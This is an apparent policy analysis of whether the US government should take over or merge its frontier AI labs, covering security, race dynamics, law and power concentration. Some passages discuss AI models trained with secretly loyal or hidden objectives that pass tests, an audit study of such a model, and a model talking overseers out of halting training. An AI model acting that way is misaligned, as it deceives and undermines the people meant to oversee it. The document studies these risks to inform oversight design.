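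China would also have more reason to attack a merged project, and might start earlier, before the defences were ready. A successful thief might get the work of every American lab at once. Forethought therefore thinks a merger would do more to keep AI away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without a merger. The Harrises' findings about spying at the frontier labs suggest that this would take a lot of work.

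Tight security might make the project less safe. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that cutting a site off from outside networks and watching its staff closely could deter the best researchers. Putting everything in one place would also make the project easier to destroy in a single military attack. A shorter version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), adds that secrecy would prevent the open research and broad collaboration that hard safety problems need. Outside researchers can now test a public model and publish its faults, but a secret project would have to find most of its model's faults by itself.

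### Forethought's verdict

Forethought's best guess is that merging a country's AI companies into a single national project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. It doubts that a merger would greatly reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, because China would probably speed up in response and regulation could deal with much of the racing at home.

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many estimates. A reader who puts it much higher might accept a more dangerous concentration of power in return for a small improvement in safety. They also say they would be wrong if only a single project could be made secure enough, if China had too few chips to respond, or if someone designed reliable checks on the project's power.

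They think that whether a project is good or bad matters more than whether there is one project or several. To work well, either approach needs a capable government to manage the project or regulate the companies. A government that regulates badly would probably run a project badly too, so it makes little sense to compare a well-run project with badly regulated companies.

### What would the government want?

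A national project would follow the government's priorities, and senior US officials have mostly talked about speed. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). The Harrises thought Wright's department would be the most likely to oversee a superintelligence project.

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, has gone further. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that "speed wins; speed dominates", and that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks" (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told the leaders of its main projects to demonstrate progress every month. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge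 Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* quotes the same strategy as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

That sentence is about how quickly the armed forces should adopt AI, not how carefully a lab should build superintelligence, and it may use "alignment" loosely. Trump's memo on AI in national security sets a stricter standard. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memo requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and makes proof of this a condition of the contract. Commanders don't want weapons they can't control. But a general can insist on a controllable system today without agreeing to delay a stronger one for six months.

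On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei said the AI industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. When reporters asked President Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he allowed that some guardrails were possible, but said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC13 Houston, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted some safety measures, as long as the country didn't lose its lead. David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the company heads they could simply agree not to build superintelligence.

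That weekend, the heads of three competing labs were more willing to slow down than President Trump was. A single American project under his control would presumably have carried on. But the companies kept releasing flagship models too, and later that month Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord. Governments also change, and Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called for decisive action to slow AI development.

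Even a president who wanted to slow down would need officials who could recognize the danger. In early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency, tried to dismiss all federal staff still on probation. Rendall and colleagues note that these included most of the government's AI employees, some of whom worked on safety.

### Why might a project built to beat China refuse to stop?

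The government would need a strong reason to take over or merge some of the country's most valuable companies, and the most popular one in Washington is beating China. Forethought warns that using this justification could make a pause politically harder, even if the merger had lengthened the country's lead. Officials who had spent years telling Congress that the country must win would have to explain why they were stopping.

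Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a rational government might go ahead anyway. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. A government that sees these two outcomes as equally bad will build the system, because building it carries the lower risk.

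The same reasoning applies to a pause. Suppose six months of alignment work would lower the chance of losing control from 10% to 4%, but would give China an 8% chance of getting there first. The total risk of either outcome would be about 12% if the government waited and 10% if it didn't, so it would go ahead without waiting. Someone who cared only about keeping AI under human control would wait, because if a Chinese system would be as risky as the hurried American one, waiting would cut the overall chance of losing control from 10% to about 4.5%. So even a rational project with no domestic rival might not put safety first.

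Officials might accept much greater risks than these. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, who compare an AI race to the Cold War, when some people said "Better dead than Red". The three warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. People who want a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But then China would see a successful American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the project's data centres before it was finished. A long American lead might therefore provoke a war. China might hold back if the race were close enough that it believed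 it could still win, but then the American lead would be too short to allow a pause for safety. Spying leads to a similar dilemma, because China keeps up if its spies succeed and has more reason to use force if they fail.

A war is less likely than this suggests, because governments may not be so well informed. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that seems harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger of an attack would rise sharply if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, which is when the leaders of Aschenbrenner's project would want to pause.

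Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better to hold back. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each country does best by making the same choice as the other. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so verification doesn't need to be perfect.

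The result depends on the low score for racing alone, which reflects the paper's view that even the winner would probably suffer war, loss of control or the end of its democracy. If that score were above 10, each country would race whatever the other did. American officials who say that whoever wins AI wins seem to value winning that highly. If they founded a national project to win the race, they would also give China a reason to think that the United States would not hold back.

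### One chance of disaster or several?

Whatever the government's motives, merging the labs has the advantage that fewer labs mean fewer chances for someone to miss a fatal flaw, as with the unilateralist's curse. If each of three labs has an independent 10% chance of missing one, the chance that at least one lab does is about 27%. A single project with a 20% chance, twice that of any one lab, would still be safer for the country.

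The single project's advantage shrinks if the labs' mistakes are not independent. Labs that use the same tests will tend to miss the same flaws. If all three always succeeded or failed together, their combined risk would be 10%, the same as for one lab, and a single project twice as careless would be riskier. A single project would also have no competitor with the skill and motive to point out its mistakes.

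Relying on one project might also mean relying on one approach to alignment. Suppose there are three approaches, each with an independent 40% chance of working, and that using one that fails is catastrophic:

- If three labs each use a different approach, all three have to work, and the chance of that is about 6%.
- If a single project bets on one approach, the chance is 40%.
- If a single project tries all three, can tell which ones work, and waits if none of them does, the chance that it can safely go ahead is 78%. Otherwise it never builds the system.

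The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how it can help to have many groups looking for a solution but hurt if each deploys its own. Companies could get the same benefit if they shared their results and waited for one another, but they have less reason to wait. The project's advantage also disappears if its researchers can't tell which approaches work, or if its leaders won't wait for them to find out.

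### Can good design make safety come first?

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how to run a government project more safely, but takes no position on whether a merger is wise. Hastings-Woodhouse sees one clear advantage over separate companies, which is that a single project could set one list of dangers that require a pause without worrying that a less careful domestic competitor would take the lead.

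Under her plan, even a junior member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so that it couldn't talk them out of stopping the run. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. If the concern looked credible, it would reach the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to extend the pause. Similarly, any production worker in Toyota's factories can stop the line. Because the plan carries some risk of sabotage, longer pauses would need more senior approval.

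The project would also have to stop before and after a model's main training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before it gained access to more systems or computing power. At each of these points, the technical teams would have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that it was safe to continue. The project could go on only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The system's builders would therefore have the burden of proof, which normally falls on employees who worry that a system is dangerous.

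A project that really followed Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would put safety first. Writing in 2025, she admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than that year's. She therefore expects pauses, and accepts that the project would move more slowly towards AGI until researchers made the necessary breakthroughs.

Her other proposals deal with many of the objections to a single project:

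| Objection | Proposed remedy | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders ignore worried staff | Staff can report concerns anonymously through a representative, and a panel must try to resolve them | A good deal, if staff trust the process |
| Teams play down the risks of their own models | Separate groups estimate the risks and audit the safety work | A good deal, if the groups are independent |
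| The project relies on one approach to alignment | A separate team works on each promising approach | A good deal, if there is time to compare them |
| AI speeds up research faster than people can check it | A firm limit on how much AI may speed up the work | A good deal, but it would shorten the lead |
| Officials exaggerate Chinese progress | The people who assess China do not work with those who build the AI | Somewhat, if leaders listen to them |
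| China speeds up in response | Officials prepare for crises and develop ways to verify a treaty | Little, unless China agrees to a treaty |
| The government cares more about winning | A board of experts can refuse to let the project continue | It depends on the law and on who appoints the board |

The idea of separating intelligence work from AI development comes from the history of the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. Exaggerated fear of China could lead an AI project to repeat the mistake, and the project's builders might encourage that fear because it would bring them more money and fewer delays.

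The board matters most, because it could stop a project whose leaders wanted to go on. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to consist of civilian experts with binding powers, which the scientists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee in 1945 did not have. One of her models is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, no more than three from the same party, and the Senate confirms them. The Department of Energy can reject that board's recommendations, but the AI project would have to obey its board.

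A president who cared mainly about beating China could appoint people who agreed with him, and a worried Congress could change the law halfway through a race. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the project might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that a foreign adversary would overtake it. Congress would also have to create the board, and ABC13 Houston notes that even narrow attempts to regulate AI have failed over the years.

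A Congress willing to pass such a law could do so without first merging the companies. Forethought suggests that several projects could continue if each had to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

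## Could a government take over or merge its leading AI companies?

Congress could take over the American frontier labs, or merge them, if it passed a law and paid their owners. A president acting alone could do far less, but could still put a company under heavy pressure. Even with a new law, the government would need access to computers that mostly belong to other companies, and it would have to keep researchers who could resign at any time.

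### What can a president do alone?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) probably doesn't let the president merge AI labs, as the president does in *AI 2027*. Congress passed the law in 1950 for the Korean War, and three parts remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and prioritize them over other work. Title III pays for new production through loans and purchases. Title VII includes, among other provisions, the power to gather information, which President Biden used to make AI companies report on their training.

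Title I of the Defense Production Act might let the government move computing power from one lab to another. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Title I's best-established use is to get the government a product before other customers. Title I also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Presidents have hardly used this power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how courts would apply it to data centres. A president might argue that it covers reserving cloud computers for one lab, but Title I gives no clear power to make shareholders sell, dismiss a company's managers or merge it with a competitor.

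Title II of the original Defense Production Act (DPA) let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The DPA doesn't mention buying shares either. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reports that Senator Jack Reed pointed this out at a hearing when he asked a defence official for the legal basis of the department's equity stakes. The official would not say when the department would supply one.

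The remaining parts of the Defense Production Act (DPA) are temporary. Congress let them lapse for ten months in 1990–91 and again in the autumn of 2025. Agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the next expiry date to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the funding act in early September. A separate bill, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0, would renew the DPA for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. Since the president declares national emergencies himself, this limit might not restrain him much.

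### The steel seizure of 1952

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Harry Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills, even though he had more legal authority to seize property than a president has now. Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize the mills in April, eight weeks before the ruling, because steelworkers were about to strike and he wanted to keep weapons production going. The companies' own presidents kept running the mills, but under government orders.

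Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed the seizure. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it hadn't met them. One was the DPA, whose seizure procedure the government had called "much too cumbersome". Congress let that procedure expire the following year. A version of the other statute survives, and lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. To use it against an AI lab, government lawyers would have to argue that the lab counts as a plant.

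The ruling leaves more room for emergencies than Black's opinion suggests. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that only two of the nine justices flatly denied that a president could seize an industry without permission from Congress. The three dissenters and one justice who voted against Truman thought presidents had some such power. A court that believed a catastrophe was near might be more lenient.

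A president who seized an AI company might also get what he wanted before a court ruled against him. The government held the steel mills for eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled and it had to return them. That would be long enough to copy a frontier lab's models and learn its methods, which no court could fully reverse.

Black wrote that Congress, by contrast, can authorize the taking of private property for public use. It would need to pass a law that transfers ownership of the labs, puts them all under one project and pays for it.

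### How much would a takeover cost?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, which normally means the market value. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), and OpenAI was valued at $852 billion that summer. Taking both would have cost about $1.2 trillion, more than a sixth of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends in a year. Google's lab has no separate price because it is part of a company worth trillions of dollars, which uses the lab's models throughout its business.

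The actual cost could be far higher or lower. If the government took over a lab because it was close to superintelligence, the owners would claim compensation for the enormous profits they expected. The government could argue that a system too dangerous to use was worth little.

A market crash would make the labs cheaper to buy, and *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes a takeover after one. The government can also gain control by rescuing a company. In September 2008, when the insurer AIG was close to bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve offered it an $85 billion loan in return for 79.9% of the company. The government sold its last shares in 2012 and made a profit overall. But a country can't count on its labs running out of money shortly before their systems become dangerous.

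A government that only wants the labs to pause may not have to buy or compensate them. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle the landowners to compensation. AI companies could argue that a model loses its value much faster than land does. Even if they won, paying for a six-month pause should cost far less than buying the companies.

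### What happened when the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic?

In 2026 the Department of War tried to make the frontier lab Anthropic change a contract that barred the department from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" within three days and threatened to invoke the DPA if he refused.

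It was unclear whether the law supported the threat. Rozenshtein explains that if the department wanted the same Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was ordering an existing product on new terms, and the act's broad wording on allocation would help that argument. Ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain work would be closer to demanding a new product. The act does not clearly allow such a demand, and by default the regulations let companies turn down orders for things they don't supply. Forced retraining might also violate Anthropic's freedom of speech, though courts haven't settled whether training a model is a form of speech.

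Amodei refused on 26 February, and the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. President Trump and Hegseth also told every federal agency to stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work.

Anthropic won one case and lost the other. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one of the designations. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The court found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

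On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk even if its motives are good. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old one for ever. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term rather than for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a company that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to obey Hegseth or risk the same label.

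On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

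So far the government has shown only that it can drop a supplier, which is far from being able to run one. Anthropic kept its models and its two restrictions, and went on to release Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. A company that depended on federal contracts would have found it harder to refuse. Competition between the labs also helped the government. Rozenshtein notes that other leading companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI for classified work too, so Hegseth had other suppliers. But he was demanding fewer limits on how the government could use AI. If the government instead asked every lab to slow down, it couldn't enforce that by taking its business to a competitor.

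### Researchers, computers and foreign offices

The government could buy a lab's models and still lose the people who know how to build the next ones. jhallard, who worked at a frontier lab for several years, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a few researchers make the difference between a leading lab and a mediocre one. Much of what they know isn't written down. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, and many of the best researchers are already rich enough to leave on principle. Meta hired stars from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it had not regained a place among the top labs.

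OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back in charge within five days.

jhallard imagines the government gradually taking control of Anthropic. Employees stop working late, and three or four essential people leave in a month. Investors worry that the state will seize what they paid for, so the lab struggles to raise money and needs a bailout. The government gets seats on the board in return, and customers move to better models. By the end it controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

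The story is invented, and it depends on the unhappy researchers having somewhere better to go. If the government merged every American lab, they would have no domestic competitor to join, though they could still retire or move abroad. Researchers may also lose bargaining power as the labs automate research. jhallard points out that a lab that relied on 15 executives would be much easier to control than one that relied on 200 researchers. A takeover might therefore become easier around the time AI became dangerous enough to need one.

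Many researchers at American labs are foreigners on visas, and security clearances generally go only to citizens. A secret project would have to turn away some of the best researchers or change the rules. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, and Congress couldn't order the staff there to move to a guarded site in the United States.

Computers would be another large expense. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, so buying the labs would give the government their rental contracts but not the data centres. It would also inherit their commitments to buy computing power, some worth tens of billions of dollars. But a few cloud companies could stop most American training runs if the law required them to, which is one reason it would be easier to halt the labs than to take them over.

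A merger would probably slow the labs down at first. If it halved their pace for six months, the country would lose three months of its lead, which is only two to four months according to the latest public indexes. Pooling the labs' chips might make up the lost time later, but the merged project would start with little or no lead to use for safety work.

### What earlier takeovers cost

The closest American precedent for merging rival companies is the wartime takeover of the railways. In 1917 the railway companies tried to coordinate military and civilian traffic voluntarily, but by winter freight had jammed the network. At the end of December President Wilson took control under a power Congress had granted the year before. He put the treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. McAdoo pooled the companies' freight cars and sent goods by shorter routes, regardless of which company owned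 the track. The companies kept their property, and the government paid them rent based on their average income over three earlier years.

McAdoo asked Congress for another five years of control, but Congress refused, and the companies got their lines back in March 1920. The government had lost more than $1 billion by then, partly because wages had risen faster than the rates it charged.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a more complete monopoly. A civilian commission took over the army's laboratories and factories in January 1947, and only the government could own the material for atomic bombs. The government had built the industry itself, so it had no private companies to buy out. But it had trouble keeping staff, and many leading scientists left Los Alamos for universities soon after the war.

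| Takeover | What the government took | How long it lasted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917 | Control of many private companies, but not ownership | 26 months | More than $1 billion in losses |
| Atomic energy, 1947 | An industry that the army had built | 7 years for reactors, 17 for nuclear fuel | About $2 billion, mostly spent during the war |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Control of most of the country's mills | 8 weeks | No purchase, because the court ended the seizure |
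| AIG, 2008 | 79.9% of one company | 4 years | $85 billion at first, which the government later recovered |

Taking over the frontier AI labs would combine difficulties from the first two cases, because the labs are rival private companies, as the railways were, and depend on scarce scientists, as the bomb did. Following the railway model would be cheaper than buying the labs, because the government would pay the owners rent and set a date for returning their business. But the 1918 formula based rent on past income, so a company that had been losing money, as OpenAI has, would get nothing, and its owners would go to court for more.

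### Would control come gradually or in a crisis?

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts soft nationalization in three stages. The government would first require information about models, then set conditions for their training and release, and finally bring the labs into secret government work. It would consider a full takeover only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

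By June 2026 the process had begun. An executive order created a voluntary scheme that would let the government examine new models for 30 days before release, but rejected compulsory licences. The government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way round the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted officials. The Cairo Review stresses that nobody had settled who had the right to make such a decision.

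In a 2025 forecasting exercise, six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts were also sceptical that the government could manage AI development directly, according to the Washington Examiner op-ed *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The op-ed argues for a partnership like the one that produced Covid vaccines. Such doubts are reasonable, because private companies supply nearly all the electricity, steel and computers that the American armed forces depend on. Nuclear weapons are unusual in needing so much state control. If AI is more like electricity, the government can protect its military uses and leave the rest alone.

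One objection is that these arguments treat AI as an ordinary industry. Officials who believed that a lab was about to build something that could kill everyone, or let China dominate the world, would worry less about share prices and compensation. jhallard assumes that a government in that position would change the law. Congress can move fast when it is frightened. In 2008 it approved $700 billion to rescue the banks within two weeks of the request.

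The Cairo Review lists events that could have this effect:

- a model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold
- officials learn about a major training run too late
- the armed forces come to depend on a lab's models
- China makes a breakthrough

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

The gradual path looks more likely for now, but a crisis could remove the legal and political obstacles in weeks. Clearing staff for secret work, agreeing on who was in charge and getting several labs' software running together would take longer. A government that thought it might need a single project would have to prepare before the crisis, as the White House does in *AI 2027*.

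### Is China better placed to merge its labs?

Beijing has much more power over its companies than Washington does. It can withhold approval for a model, direct computing power to favoured companies and give firms informal orders. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market launch, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. In 2015 China also merged its two main train makers, which had been undercutting each other for foreign contracts. But the state already owned both, whereas many of China's leading AI labs are private.

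Western observers disagree about how much the Chinese state already runs AI research. The Washington Examiner op-ed says the government directly oversees it. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering" and describes companies that compete intensely in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. It finds no evidence that the labs are deeply involved in China's military industry. The Cairo Review's account is more detailed and fits better with Anthropic's count of 13 top labs.

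Beijing has less need to own its labs because it can influence them in many other ways. It also has reason to be careful about taking them over, because Chinese labs, like American ones, need talented engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A state lab that lost its best people or spent its time reporting to officials could fall behind, even if it had more chips than any other lab in the country. China's planners seem to understand this, since their policies emphasize better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private companies.

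China is therefore better placed to make all its labs stop at once, and probably to pool their computers. It is less clear whether China could merge 13 labs into one that stayed near the frontier. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider tougher measures if a vital lab resisted its guidance, if a war over Taiwan threatened, or if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies with different priorities. Beijing could see an American merger as evidence that American labs had crossed that threshold. Chinese analysts already see Washington's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the American government will not let a company's values limit how the government uses AI.

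## What would one project do to the balance of power and to outside oversight?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Anthropic and the Pentagon could each refuse the other because the labs were separate from the government and there was more than one lab. Merging the labs into one project under the president's control would change both conditions.

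### How would a merger concentrate power?

A single project would hold the country's best chips and models, and no other Western organization would have anything similar. Forethought points out that the project would also face fewer people with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. Engineers at competing labs know how a developer might hide a model's faults, and their companies gain if they reveal a competitor's, but a merger would give them all the same employer.

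With a single project, the public would probably get weaker AI, and get it later. Competing companies have to sell their best systems or lose customers to a rival that does. After Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI began selling a record-setting model within weeks. A monopoly could have kept such a model to itself for years. Forethought expects access to the best AI to matter much more in future, when it may greatly increase what people can do. A newspaper or an opposition party would then be using old models to challenge a government that has the newest ones.

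Chinese labs would limit the gap for a while. Anyone can download their best models, which are only a few months behind the American ones. An American project that offered the public something much worse would lose users to the Chinese models, unless Washington banned them. But this limit would weaken if the project pulled further ahead of China, as its founders would want.

The project and the White House would also grow closer. Forethought notes that a president can give one lab far more attention than he could give each of five. The project would be able to use the government's money and legal powers. The president would gain an adviser that few people could check, whereas today an official who doubts what one lab says about its model can ask another lab.

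### Could a small group use the project to seize power?

Anyone who wanted to take over a country has so far needed the help of thousands of people, who could refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024, some soldiers were slow to carry out orders to clear the parliament. Lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within about three hours. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could weaken this protection in three ways:

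- AI systems could replace soldiers, police and officials. If these systems obeyed whoever was in charge, a leader would no longer need people who might refuse an illegal order.
- Someone inside a lab could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person. The model would pass its tests and behave normally until that person needed it.
- A few people could have sole use of AI that was better than any human at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

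A merger makes sole use easier, because the project has no competitor with similar systems and no commercial need to sell its own. It also makes a secret loyalty more dangerous. If the armed forces buy from three labs, a corrupted model from one lab controls only some military systems, and the other labs' models might detect it. If every automated system in the government comes from a single developer, one secret loyalty could reach all of them. It could also spread to later models, since the labs increasingly use AI to build AI.

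Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test that helps show how hard such a loyalty would be to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer does, and failed. This is limited evidence, because the teams knew there was something to find and the goal was fairly harmless. But it suggests that independent auditors need deep access, and a secret project would have the fewest independent people to give that access to.

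Merging three labs into one project would reduce the number of leaders in a position to attempt a coup from three to one. If each leader were equally likely to try, the merger would lower the total risk only if an attempt from inside the project were less than three times as likely to succeed as one from inside a separate lab. That seems doubtful, because a plotter at one of three labs would have to overcome the government and two other labs with similar AI, while the head of the single project might already have the president's support.

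The people in charge may be tempted to keep power even if they start with good intentions. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, imagines leaders who intend to hand power back but fear a trial for the reckless decisions they made along the way, so they ask their AI how to avoid one. Kokotajlo used to think that the best protection against people who would use AGI to seize power was for good people to build it first, but he now expects even good people to be tempted.

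All of this assumes AI that can do the work of generals and officials and reliably obeys its owners. Solving alignment would make a coup easier, because a plotter also needs an obedient system. A project that used its lead to solve alignment would still have to decide whom the system should obey.

### Are private labs any more accountable?

Ackerman complains that rich men control the frontier labs, and no voter chose them. Glickman, Kak and Myers West, two of whom run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, say the companies use the race with China to portray any limit on their power as unpatriotic. They also doubt that promoting national monopolies makes a country more competitive, which is an argument against both a single project and favours for the existing companies.

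Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that if the first project to develop AGI has a real prospect of growing into a world government, it is better for a government to lead it than for a company to. A government at least has elections, courts and a constitution. This view is compatible with Hadshar and Davidson's preference for several projects, because a person could prefer several labs to any monopoly and still prefer a public monopoly to a private one.

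Voters can remove a government only on election day and only for things they know about. In November 1944 Americans re-elected Franklin Roosevelt without knowing that he was building an atomic bomb. Even his running mate, Harry Truman, didn't know. An AI takeoff could begin and end between elections. Gan's model assumes that it lasts 18 months if three labs race, which could fit between a presidential election and the midterms.

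Private ownership is only a partial protection against the state. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits. Still, a punished company can sue in open court, as Anthropic did, and everyone can read the judgment. By contrast, the manager of a government laboratory who gets an order from the president can obey or resign.

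### What could outsiders learn about a secret project?

Private labs are far from open. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that labs typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expected the delay to grow as AI became more powerful. But outsiders still have several ways to learn what private labs are doing, and classification would close or narrow most of them.

| Source of information | Private labs today | A secret state project |
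|---|---|---|
| Using the models | Anyone can test a model after its release | Only people with clearance, unless the project releases a version |
| Safety tests | Companies publish results and sometimes hire outside testers | Cleared testers report to officials |
| Safety research | Companies choose what to publish | Officials choose, and secrecy is the default |
| Worried staff | They can resign and speak, within the limits of their contracts | They risk prison if they reveal secrets to the public |
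| The press | Reporters talk to staff, customers and investors | Reporters depend on leaks, which the government investigates |
| Courts | Companies have to hand over evidence | The government can withhold evidence as a state secret |
| Congress | Members can question executives in public | A few members hear evidence in private |
| Government inspectors | They have little regular access | They can demand records, if the president lets them work |

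The state project does better in the last row. Hastings-Woodhouse says each federal agency has an inspector general who can obtain its records, issue subpoenas and hear complaints from staff. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector could investigate it. The inspector reports to Congress twice a year, and a public version without secrets must follow within 60 days. No private lab faces similar oversight. However, few inspectors understand AI well enough to challenge a lab's safety work, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with a technical staff, like the ones Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue.

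**Outside testing and research.** Kokotajlo expects that in a secret project a few dozen people would have to work out whether the latest models were safe. A similarly small group of company leaders and a few people from the executive branch would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts, because each one might leak. Classification could also restrict researchers who had never worked for the project. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 a court used that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together from unclassified material. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information. A similar law for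 AI could prevent a university from publishing a flaw it had found by itself.

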